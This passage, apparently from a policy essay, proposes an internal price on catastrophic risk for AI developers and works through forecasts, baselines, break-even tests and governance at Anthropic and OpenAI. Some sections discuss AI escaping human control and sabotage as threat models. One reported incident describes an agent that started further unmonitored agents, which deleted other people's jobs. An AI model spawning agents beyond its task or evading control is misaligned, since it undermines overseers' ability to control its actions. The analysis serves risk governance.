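Righetti also ran simulations that draw each input at random from a range of plausible values. The estimated risk is 0.15 percent without AI and 1.05 percent with it, but the 90 percent ranges are very wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 percent without AI and 0.15 to 12.75 percent with it. An epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people on average. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year without AI to 14,000 with it, though the figure with AI could range from about 1,200 to 305,000. Using a value of a statistical life of about $8.75 million, Righetti values the 12,000 additional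 deaths at $100 billion a year.

The inputs vary widely in quality. Education statistics show roughly how many graduates there are, and past pandemics show how many people an epidemic might kill, but there is hardly any evidence on how many people would try. Righetti assumes that twice as many people outside the first group would try once AI made success more likely. Without that assumption, the risk with AI would be about 0.7 percent instead of 1.1 percent. Nearly half of the estimated increase therefore comes from a guess about human motives, which can't be checked by testing AI models.

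The result depends heavily on this guess. Another model, *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), bases its rate of attacks on the 30 mass murders in 2017, whereas Righetti's inputs imply fewer than three attempts a year without AI. Replacing one figure with the other would change the result more than tenfold before anyone had tested an AI model. Anterola and colleagues apply a similar method to biological misuse but consider the evidence too thin to support a numerical estimate.

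### Asking experts

When data are lacking, analysts ask people for estimates. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again, a procedure known as the Delphi method. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, required 50 such estimates from each expert, because the answers depended on how capable the AI was.

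The experts disagreed more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of success. One expert's estimate for one factor was three times lower with AI than without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value. Murray and colleagues also asked an AI model to play five experts. Its estimates of the total increase in risk were lower than the human experts' estimates, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

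Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of prediction), checked Righetti's model. Their median estimates rose from 0.1 percent a year without AI to 0.6 percent with it, close to Righetti's own. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first and the 90 percent ranges of some individuals didn't overlap. The typical reviewer's range covered a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

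A larger survey did not show its participants Righetti's estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters about a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, reached several levels of ability. Different groups of people tend to agree more where there is a historical record. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did, but for natural pathogens the two groups' medians were 1 percent and 0.85 percent, as Bridget Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

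### A forecast that met a test

Forecasters rarely find out how accurate their estimates of this kind were, but some did in 2025, when the non-profit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About half had only the internet, and the others also had LLMs. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people beforehand what share of each group would complete the three main tasks, and reported the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

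| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest from the result. They may have underestimated how hard it is for a beginner.

In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), four of 77 people with LLMs succeeded, against five of 76 without. With numbers this small, the result is compatible with anything from LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters to LLMs multiplying it by 2.6. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable. Still, it shows the danger of inferring laboratory skill from written answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), LLMs raised novices' accuracy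 on computer-based biology problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. After the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers, the range narrowed and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The drop was small because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

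The most useful question for a developer was how high forecasters would put the outbreak risk if a repeat trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5 percent without. The median answer was 0.7 percent. A fivefold difference in success rates would roughly double the forecast risk. A developer could collect conditional forecasts like these before it tests a model, then use the test result to set its estimate of added risk. That would make it harder to adjust the estimate afterwards to suit a release date.

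### Why a forecast for the decade doesn't price a release

The best-known estimates of AI risk are for the technology as a whole. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent (Fortune, 2026). Other researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger's figure is more than 300 times the 0.03 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2050 that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament.

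Even if Hubinger is right, the ten percent figure covers ten years and every AI developer, so it doesn't give a charge for any one release. Ten percent is 100,000 micro-units. If developers make 200 major releases in those ten years (an invented number), the average is 500 micro-units per release. At $4.8 billion per micro-unit, the charge for an average release would be $2.4 trillion, more than Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading.

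But Hubinger also thinks current risks are low, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Most of the 100,000 micro-units must therefore come from later, more powerful systems. If a release today adds a thousandth of the average, or half a micro-unit, the charge is $2.4 billion. We can't tell from the forecast alone which of the two charges is more accurate.

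The forecast also includes danger that would remain if Anthropic closed tomorrow. To get the added risk of a release, Hubinger would have to forecast the same decade with and without the release, then subtract. For a release that adds five micro-units, the two forecasts might be 10.0000 and 10.0005 percent, a difference too small for anyone to judge by intuition.

A company-wide forecast is more useful as a check on the total. Suppose a developer's leaders believe their company adds a 1 percent chance of catastrophe over the decade, or 10,000 micro-units, but the charges on its projects add up to only 50 micro-units. The project estimates then leave out most of the risk the leaders believe exists. The missing risk might come from decisions to train a model, which the company doesn't charge for, or from the pressure that its progress puts on rivals.

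### Choosing the baseline

The risk a decision adds depends on the alternative it is compared with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference from a baseline "marginal risk" and lists baselines that include the state of the world in an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

The choice can change the charge tenfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. One micro-unit of that risk, a one-in-a-million chance, means 2.5 expected deaths, which cost $35.5 million at $14.2 million each. Suppose also that the chance of such an epidemic next year is 2,500 micro-units if a company releases its new model.

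| Baseline | Risk without the release | Added risk | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI models at all | 1,500 micro-units | 1,000 micro-units | $35.5 billion |
| The company's previous model is available | 2,000 micro-units | 500 micro-units | $17.8 billion |
| A competitor's new model is available too | 2,400 micro-units | 100 micro-units | $3.6 billion |

When a company is deciding whether to release a model now or hold it, the right baseline is the world as it would be if the company held the model, including any model a competitor has already released. Using a world without AI as the baseline would charge the company for harm it can't prevent by waiting, though that baseline is the right one for estimating how much risk AI has created altogether.

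A rule that allows any small increase in risk over the previous model can be dangerous. If every release raises the total risk by 5 percent, no single step looks alarming, but 20 of them multiply the risk by more than two and a half. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. A price handles it better because five increases of 100 micro-units cost as much as one of 500, but this works only if every company pays for its own increases.

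### When others would release anyway

A company may cite a competitor's model that is already available, but it may also cite its prediction that a competitor is about to release one. Suppose five companies can each release a model with the same dangerous ability. The first release adds 500 micro-units, and each later one adds only 50, since most attackers need just one model. If all five release, they add 700 micro-units.

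If each company assumes that another will release first, each charges itself for 50 micro-units. Together they pay for 250, and nobody pays for the other 450. Each company's release also helps make the others' assumption true, although no risk would have been added if all five had held off.

A company that is honestly unsure should weight the two cases. With a 90 percent chance that a competitor releases anyway, the added risk is

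0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 50 = 95 micro-units

At a 50 percent chance, it is 275. The added risk also depends on timing. If the 500 micro-units are a yearly risk and the competitor will release in two months, going first still adds about 83 micro-units over those two months.

One way to make the charges add up is to use the Shapley value, which averages each company's contribution over every possible order of release. Murray and colleagues use it to divide the increase in cyber risk among the parts of an attack. Here, each of the five companies would pay for 140 of the 700 micro-units. The drawback is that a company charged for 140 micro-units might hold back a model even though doing so would prevent only 50.

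The assumption that a second model adds little risk is doubtful. Williams and colleagues argue that, for misuse, it holds only if attackers know about the more dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The company also has to know how capable and how well safeguarded its competitor's model is, which the competitor may keep secret. Nevertheless, at least six of the 13 safety frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. If companies act on such comparisons, the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone.

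The argument that a competitor's recklessness reduces the risk a company adds mostly fails for loss of control. If two companies each build a system with an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 percent. The second system adds 9,900 micro-units of risk, almost as much as the first.

### Decisions that survive a large error

An estimate of added risk could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and in some cases by a factor of 1,000. Whether that matters depends on how close the decision is. In break-even analysis, a developer works out how much risk a safeguard would have to remove to be worth its cost, rather than estimating how much it does remove.

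In the invented release example, the safeguards cost $60 million. At $4.8 billion per micro-unit, they pay for themselves if they remove

$60 million ÷ $4.8 billion = 0.0125 micro-units

The company's estimate was three micro-units.

| Decision | Cost | Estimated risk removed | Break-even | How far the estimate can be too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the safeguards | $60 million | 3 micro-units | 0.0125 micro-units | 240 times |
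| Hold for three months instead of releasing with safeguards | $340 million | 2 micro-units | 0.07 micro-units | 28 times |

The company should buy the safeguards even if its risk estimate is 100 times too high. Holding the model is still justified if the estimate is ten times too high, but not if it is 100 times too high. If the price covers lives worldwide, at $116 billion per micro-unit, the estimate could be about 5,800 times too high before the safeguards stopped being worth buying, and about 680 times too high before holding the model stopped being justified.

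Holding is a closer decision than the table suggests, because it also delays benefits to outsiders. In the earlier example of AI-developed medicines, those benefits offset about seven micro-units, while holding removes only two. Crude estimates are therefore good enough for deciding whether to buy cheap safeguards, but much less reliable for deciding whether to delay.

Cybercrime offers an example with real data. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to cybercrime losses. They start from existing losses of $500 billion a year, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the addition could be between $14 billion and $136 billion. That whole range is far above their reference point of $1 billion a year. Even if AI defences cancelled out all the extra phishing and other common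 attacks, $18 billion would remain. They are much less sure about the effect of restricting the model to vetted customers. To keep the added losses below $1 billion, the restrictions would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what it would be if the model were public, and nobody has measured whether they do.

Ranking safeguards within one pathway is easier still. If one safeguard halves an attacker's chance of success and another of the same cost cuts it by a tenth, the first is better whether three people a year would try or 30, because the number of attackers multiplies the benefit of both. This method helps least when a developer has to divide its budget between different dangers, because an error in the estimated number of would-be bioterrorists and an error in the estimated chance that a model escapes control don't cancel out.

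Rankings can also point to safeguards outside the company. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that the 46 surveyed experts lowered their forecasts almost to the starting level when they assumed both safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. A developer that compared only its own safeguards might overlook the screening, which it could support with money or lobbying.

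Uncertainty should also raise the charge. The price applies to the expected loss, which is a mean, but estimates from experts and simulations are often medians. When a few possible outcomes are enormous, the mean is much higher than the median. Righetti's median is 14,000 deaths a year. If the simulated results are roughly log-normal, as products of uncertain numbers often are, the mean is about four times as high, or nearly 60,000. For a log-normal estimate whose 90 percent range covers a factor of 1,000, the mean is about nine times the median.

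A developer could go further and charge for a value near the top of the range, such as the 90th percentile. This would overcharge most projects but give teams a reason to pay for better tests, since a narrower range would usually lower the bill. Charging for the mean gives them less reason, because new evidence is not expected to raise or lower the mean on average.

### The dispute over false precision

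The people who build these models are often the most cautious about them. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to the lack of reliable estimates for rare events with enormous consequences. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) adds that in biology, unwritten hands-on skills make it hard to measure how much AI helps.

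A bad estimate can do more harm than no estimate. An estimate of two micro-units sounds like a measurement when people repeat it in a meeting without its range. It also treats every danger the analysts left out as zero. Righetti's model, for example, covers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. It leaves out governments, and weapons such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person. A team could reduce its charge on the pathways in the model while the danger from other pathways grew.

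The usual alternative is a capability threshold. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post introducing a rating system for AI developers, argues that anyone who sets such a threshold is choosing an acceptable level of risk without stating it. The post describes a common exchange in which one person calls a threshold too dangerous and another answers that the disaster has only about a 5 percent chance and that this is acceptable. They disagree about how likely the disaster is and how much risk is acceptable, and more testing of the model won't settle the second question.

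This reply is right about the hidden guess, and the release example shows how to find it. Suppose a company releases the model without safeguards for the extra $400 million, accepts a price of $4.8 billion per micro-unit, and counts no benefits to outsiders. It is acting as though the release adds less than 0.083 micro-units of risk, or about 1 in 12 million, even if it finds that figure absurdly precise.

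The post also argues that bad estimates improve once they are public, as they did in nuclear power. Active Site's trial is an encouraging example, because a forecast of 27 percent could be shown to be wrong, while a phrase like "meaningful assistance" is too vague to test. But nuclear engineers could learn from failing parts, and AI developers have less evidence to learn from for some risks. Cybercrime leaves plenty of evidence, but biological attacks leave very little, and there is no record of an AI system permanently escaping human control. Estimates of the risk of such an escape may stay poor for as long as developers need them, so for that risk a developer should rely on break-even tests with very wide margins, and on a risk ceiling or capability threshold as a backstop.

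## Where the price would enter an AI developer's decisions

A break-even test is useful only if someone has to run it before the decision is final. The leading developers already review at certain points whether a model is too dangerous to use or release, and a price on catastrophic risk would fit most easily into those reviews.

### How the developers decide now

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 8 July 2026, has four capability thresholds. One covers models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers models that can replace the scarce experts needed to design new ones. A third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage the organisations that use them. The fourth, on automated research, covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research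 engineers at up to five times the cost, or that have probably doubled the pace of AI progress.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans for itself and those it thinks the whole industry needs, but it does not promise to meet the industry standard alone. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research institute GovAI, the original policy went further and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

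Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide on the resulting training and release plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with competitors' models.

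Anthropic's promises to delay also depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead and a model past the automated-research threshold, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until the lead is gone. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. It says it might pause in other cases too, but doesn't commit to doing so.

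OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model with "high" capability in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal safety group advises the company's leadership, which makes the decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously limited releases to models with medium risk or lower.

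In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The new framework includes a step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) still calls the older framework the foundation of its approach.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. It does the same before large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

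### Where they already weigh risk against money

Anthropic already reports the result of a cost-benefit comparison, but not the amounts it compared. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic rated its main catastrophic risks as low or very low. It concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because staying at the frontier let it do useful things, such as developing safety methods that other companies could copy.

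In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company again concluded that its work passed the test. The new rating could mean that the risk doubled or that it grew a hundredfold. Without a rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much further the risk would have to rise before the work failed.

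The August report comes close to giving a rate. As thezvi quotes it, a 1 percent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A 1 percent chance is 10,000 micro-units, so expected damage of $200 billion would put the price at $20 million per micro-unit. Valuing ten million deaths at $14.2 million each would put it at $142 million. Anthropic's February report cites damage estimates that mostly count lost economic output, or losses in the United States alone, which probably explains most of the gap.

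Anthropic also has a rough probability to multiply by the price. According to thezvi, its high-end estimate for a catastrophe from a new biological or chemical weapon is 2 percent per decade, or about 2,000 micro-units a year. It expects such a weapon to do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19. At $200 million per micro-unit, the expected loss is $400 billion a year. This figure covers the total risk rather than the risk one release adds, so it can't serve as a charge, but Anthropic clearly has the inputs to calculate one.

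OpenAI's rule on competitors also trades risk against money, because holding a model back costs more once a rival is selling a similar one. With a price, the company would have to separate the effects of the rival's release. That release may reduce the risk added by OpenAI's own model, which should lower the charge, and it may raise the cost of waiting. But it gives the company no reason to value the lives at stake any less.

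### Putting a risk limit behind each capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way to make explicit the level of risk implied by a capability threshold. A company would first set a limit on risk, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. It would then use a model of how the harm could happen to find the capability level at which the risk reaches that limit. Day to day, it would rely mainly on the capability threshold, because capability tests are more reliable than risk estimates.

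To see how this works, suppose a company will accept at most a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an engineered epidemic. It expects three serious attempts a year and thinks that one in five successful releases of a virus would start an epidemic. The chance that an attempt succeeds must then stay below

0.001 ÷ (3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.0017, or about 1 in 600

The capability threshold is the level of help at which an attacker's chance of success would exceed 1 in 600. Testing this directly would be very hard, because to be fairly sure that the success rate was below 1 in 600, the company would need about 1,800 novices to try and all of them to fail. Active Site's laboratory trial had only 153 participants. In practice the company would have to test easier tasks and estimate how success at them relates to success at a whole attack.

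Koessler and colleagues expect risk limits to bring companies' behaviour closer to what society wants, help companies spend consistently on safety, and make it harder for them to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing it. Their main objection is that risk estimates are poor, and they also warn that limits give companies a reason to produce low ones. They therefore want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them. They don't settle how to choose a limit, which depends partly on how a company weighs harm against benefits and the cost of safeguards. A price would specify that weighting.

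Few companies have followed the proposal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn mostly from older high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The frameworks often didn't make clear who had the final say.

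These scores measure written commitments, so a company with a short document may be more careful in practice than its score suggests. The review also predates Anthropic's rewrite. But some findings in the newer risk reports still rest on thin evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February finding of very low risk from automated research depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

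### From the training run to the safeguards

Prices work best for small, frequent decisions, because the errors partly average out and staff can learn from earlier cases. The decision to start a large training run is large and infrequent, and the developer doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. Much of the risk also depends on how the company later uses the model.

A training run can add risk even if the company never releases the model, because thieves might steal it or rivals might speed up to match it. In its February report, Anthropic acknowledged that its progress may help other developers advance. It also said it wasn't obvious whether faster progress raises or lowers the total risk, since faster progress might, for example, keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states. If a company can't tell whether a run raises or lowers the total risk, it can't use a price to decide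 whether to go ahead. For training runs, the price is more useful for checking what the company assumes about the risk. A company that accepts a price of $4.8 billion per micro-unit and goes ahead with a run for an expected profit of $5 billion is assuming that the run adds no more than about one micro-unit.

Internal use needs its own charge, because some models never reach the public. In August Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than its best released model and was planned for internal use only. If Anthropic charged only for releases, this model would incur no charge, even though it could still sabotage research or escape. Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind, but employees may already be using the model widely by then.

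A price works well for everyday decisions about internal use, such as whether to let AI agents work without monitoring or give them access to sensitive computers. Suppose a company estimates that a year of unmonitored work by its agents, 100 million hours, adds half a micro-unit of risk. At $4.8 billion per micro-unit, that is $2.4 billion, or $24 an hour. Monitoring that costs $1 an hour is worth buying if it removes even a tenth of the risk. Because the company can count the hours, this fee resembles a carbon fee much more than a charge for a release does.

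An hourly fee for unmonitored agents would have applied to an incident at Anthropic that thezvi describes. An employee whose own AI use was unmonitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of very sensitive computers. The agent started further unmonitored agents, which deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. The mistake did little lasting harm. A team paying the fee would have had a reason to notice the extra agents sooner.

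A large AI developer makes several releases a year and can structure each one in many ways: for everyone or only for vetted customers, with or without certain tools, this month or next. A shadow price works well for choosing among these options. It is less reliable for deciding whether to release a much more capable model at all, because the company has no close precedent for it.

Decisions about the strength of safeguards are probably the best place to start using the price. AI companies adjust their filters, bug bounties and customer checks all the time, and they can estimate the cost of each change. Anthropic described such a trade-off in its February report. Its filters then targeted help with known biological weapons, and it worried that extending them to everything relevant to new weapons would hold back valuable life sciences research. It was unsure whether any such extension would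 pass a cost-benefit test.

A price would let Anthropic calculate how much wider filters must reduce risk to justify the research they block. Suppose they would block research worth $300 million a year, and a one-in-a-million chance of a new weapon killing 100 million people is priced at $1.42 billion ($14.2 million per death). The filters would then need to lower the probability of such an attack by about 0.2 in a million each year. Biologists and security experts may still disagree, but only about whether the filters would reduce the risk by that much.

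However, the charge should depend on the safeguards that are actually running, not the ones planned. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the lapse lasted eleven months and involved about 50,000 people. A single charge at release would have missed the lapse, whereas a monthly fee for unfiltered conversations would have required someone to count them.

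A price is also well suited to dividing computing power between safety research and products, since a company can shift a little at a time and reconsider every quarter. Suppose moving 1 percent of its computing power to safety research would cost $100 million a year in lost profit. At a price of $4.8 billion per micro-unit, the move is worthwhile if the research removes at least about 0.02 micro-units of risk a year. That reduction is hard to estimate because safety research often fails and may take years to produce results. Other companies may use the results, so the developer should also count the risk its research removes at those companies.

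### A release worked through

Suppose a new model adds one micro-unit of risk, defined here as a one-in-a-million chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people. That is ten expected deaths, so at $14.2 million a life the charge is $142 million. The inputs other than the value per life are invented.

The company can spend $50 million on a safeguard that removes 80 percent of the risk. That reduction is worth $113.6 million, so the company should buy the safeguard. Delaying the release until researchers have solved the rest of the problem would remove the remaining 20 percent, but the company should not delay, because this would cost $1.2 billion for a reduction worth $28.4 million.

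The result can change if the model is more dangerous or if the company applies a disproportion factor like those used in British safety regulation.

| Added risk | Disproportion factor | Most to spend on the safeguard | Most to spend on the delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 micro-unit | 1 | $114 million | $28 million | Safeguard only |
| 1 micro-unit | 10 | $1.14 billion | $284 million | Safeguard only |
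| 10 micro-units | 1 | $1.14 billion | $284 million | Safeguard only |
| 10 micro-units | 10 | $11.4 billion | $2.84 billion | Safeguard and delay |

Neither change is enough by itself. The delay passes only when the added risk in micro-units, multiplied by the factor, is more than about 42.

A factor of 10 would need defending. British rules of thumb reserve it for high risks to members of the public, but here, even with ten micro-units, someone chosen at random from the world's population would have only about a 1 in 80 million chance of dying. On that basis the factor should be closer to 2, and the delay would fail. The argument for 10 is that millions of people would die together and that the risk estimate may be much too low.

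The order of the comparisons also matters. Suppose the delay alone would remove all the risk. With ten micro-units and no disproportion factor, an analyst who compares the delay with an unprotected release will approve it, because it removes $1.42 billion of risk for $1.2 billion. But the safeguard removes $1.14 billion of that risk for $50 million. The company should therefore consider the safeguard first, then compare the cost of the delay with the remaining risk it would remove.

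The company can also use the same price to set a capability threshold before training a model. The safeguard is worth its $50 million cost once a model adds about 0.44 micro-units of risk, because removing 80 percent of that risk is worth $50 million. The company could work out what level of ability would add that much risk and require the safeguard from that level on, so that nobody has to argue about the price in the week of the release.

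### When a price works better than a ceiling

Weitzman's "Prices vs. Quantities" shows that when a regulator is unsure of the cost of avoiding harm, the choice between a price and a ceiling depends on how quickly the harm from each further unit rises compared with the cost of avoiding that unit. The result applies equally well to a headquarters setting rules for its teams.

Suppose a company's projects would together add ten micro-units of the same epidemic risk. The marginal cost of removing risk starts at either $22 million or $82 million per micro-unit, with equal probability, and rises steadily by $15 million for each micro-unit removed. Headquarters has to set its rule before the teams learn which starting cost applies. It can charge them $142 million per micro-unit or cap the total at four micro-units.

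With the price, the teams remove risk until the rate reaches $142 million, which means removing eight micro-units if safeguards are cheap and four if safeguards are expensive. With the ceiling, they remove six in either case. If safeguards are expensive, the rate at six is $172 million, which is more than the reduction is worth. If safeguards are cheap, the rate at six is $112 million, and the teams stop while further reductions are still worthwhile. Each mistake wastes $30 million.

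Now suppose that the harm per micro-unit is $142 million only when four remain, and changes by $30 million with each one more or fewer. The fixed price then allows too much risk when safeguards are expensive and pays for too much reduction when they are cheap, and the ceiling does better. Weitzman's formula covers both cases. The average advantage of the price over the ceiling is

σ²(*c* − *b*) ÷ 2*c*²

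where σ² is the variance of the uncertain cost, *c* is how fast the cost of removing another micro-unit rises, and *b* is how fast the harm from another micro-unit rises. Here σ is $30 million and *c* is $15 million. The price is $30 million better if *b* is zero, and the ceiling is $30 million better if *b* is $30 million.

For a single company's projects, *b* should be close to zero, because every micro-unit of the same catastrophe adds the same expected loss. So the enormous size of a catastrophe isn't in itself a reason to prefer a ceiling, and neither is uncertainty about the harm, as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about the cost. The harm per micro-unit does rise when the total risk becomes large, because people would then demand more compensation for each further addition. A ceiling therefore matters more for the whole industry, or for a company whose models add thousands of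 micro-units.

A limit is also better than a fee when the company directly controls something, such as a model's capability, and risk rises steeply with it. Improving a model may add almost no risk until the model can guide a novice past the last difficult step, and a great deal after that. A capability fee set slightly too low could let the company go past that point, whereas a capability threshold in roughly the right place would stop it.

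Poor risk estimates are another reason to keep capability thresholds. If a risk estimate is a hundred times too low, a ceiling on estimated risk fails in the same way as a price. A rule that stops a release if the model helps novices complete a dangerous laboratory task doesn't need an estimate of how many people would try an attack.

A company can combine the price with a looser ceiling. In the same example, headquarters might charge $142 million per micro-unit but never allow more than five micro-units to remain. The table gives each rule's average loss relative to what the company would do if it knew the costs in advance.

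| Rule | Harm per micro-unit constant | Harm per micro-unit rising |
|---|---|---|
| Price of $142 million | $0 | $40 million |
| Ceiling of four micro-units | $30 million | $10 million |
| Price of $142 million and ceiling of five | $3.75 million | $21.25 million |

The combination is not the best choice in either column, but a company that thinks the two columns are equally likely would lose an average of $12.5 million with it, compared with $20 million with either rule alone.

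A sensible scheme for an AI developer would have capability thresholds that teams could not pay to override, a yearly ceiling on total estimated risk, and a price on every micro-unit of risk below that ceiling. If the total neared the ceiling, the company would raise the price so that teams cut back before reaching it.

### The nearest formal model

*The Price of Intelligence* (2025), by Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo, models how an AI company should price and deploy its AI if it cares about the effects on the rest of society as well as its profit. The harm in their model is job disruption, not catastrophe.

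They find that a company that values general welfare as well as profit should charge less than the most profitable price, because the gains from wider use outweigh the harm to displaced workers. A company that mainly wants to keep the labour market stable should charge more than the most profitable price at first, especially if its AI may replace people on low incomes. Concern for others can therefore lead a company to raise or lower its price, depending on which effects it counts. Counting both the benefits to outsiders and the added risk can likewise make a company more or less willing to release a model.

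Despite their similarities, job displacement and catastrophic risk need different remedies. Charging customers more slows the adoption of AI and gives workers time to adjust, and the company can watch employment figures and change course. But a higher subscription price would do little to stop someone planning to build a weapon, and it would make the product worse for everyone else. To address catastrophic risk, the company needs to charge its own teams for dangerous choices through an internal price.

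### Who inside the company could hold the price

Most AI developers have no obvious person to do this. Stelling and colleagues scored developers on having a senior executive dedicated to risk, and the median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent because of its Responsible Scaling Officer.

The officer already approves model development and release decisions and oversees whether the policy has enough resources, so estimating the added risk would be a natural extension of the job. Setting the price, however, mostly means deciding how much other people's lives should count against the company's profit. The chief executive is badly placed to do that alone, since investors and staff will judge the chief executive partly on growth. The product teams are also badly placed, because they would pay the charge. The finance department can collect the charge but has no special knowledge of the risk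 or how to value it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a better candidate. Fortune reported in October 2026 that its trustees cannot directly hold company stock and that the trust elects a majority of the board. Once a year, the trustees could review the price and the rule for raising it with incomes and inflation. They would not need to follow every release, and could leave the risk estimates to people with technical knowledge.

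The trust's current powers are much weaker than this. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must also brief it regularly (Anthropic, 2026). According to thezvi, the trust did not request a review of the August report. The board approves changes to the policy and only has to consult the trust, so a majority of directors could remove the price even if the trustees objected. The trustees could replace those directors later, but perhaps not before a release.

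Anthropic already requires both the trust and the board to approve a risk report when a comparison with competitors plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. It could require the same approval whenever the chief executive wanted to release a model that failed the price test. It could also put the price and the calculation in the unredacted risk report, which at least 200 employees receive, so that people who know the model could challenge the estimate.

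OpenAI has a possible equivalent in its board's Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to hold back a model. Such a committee could set the price and approve exceptions, provided its members hear directly from the safety staff and don't gain from the release.

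## How the inputs to a risk price get manipulated

A board committee can prevent the people who pay for micro-units from controlling their price, but the charge also depends on the estimate of added risk. The product team knows the model best and will supply much of the evidence for that estimate. The team can usually lower its bill more cheaply by disputing the estimate than by making the model safer.

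A team can manipulate a risk price without lying. Experts can disagree about an input by a factor of ten, so the team can pick the more favourable assumption every time and still defend each choice.

### Five ways to lower the charge

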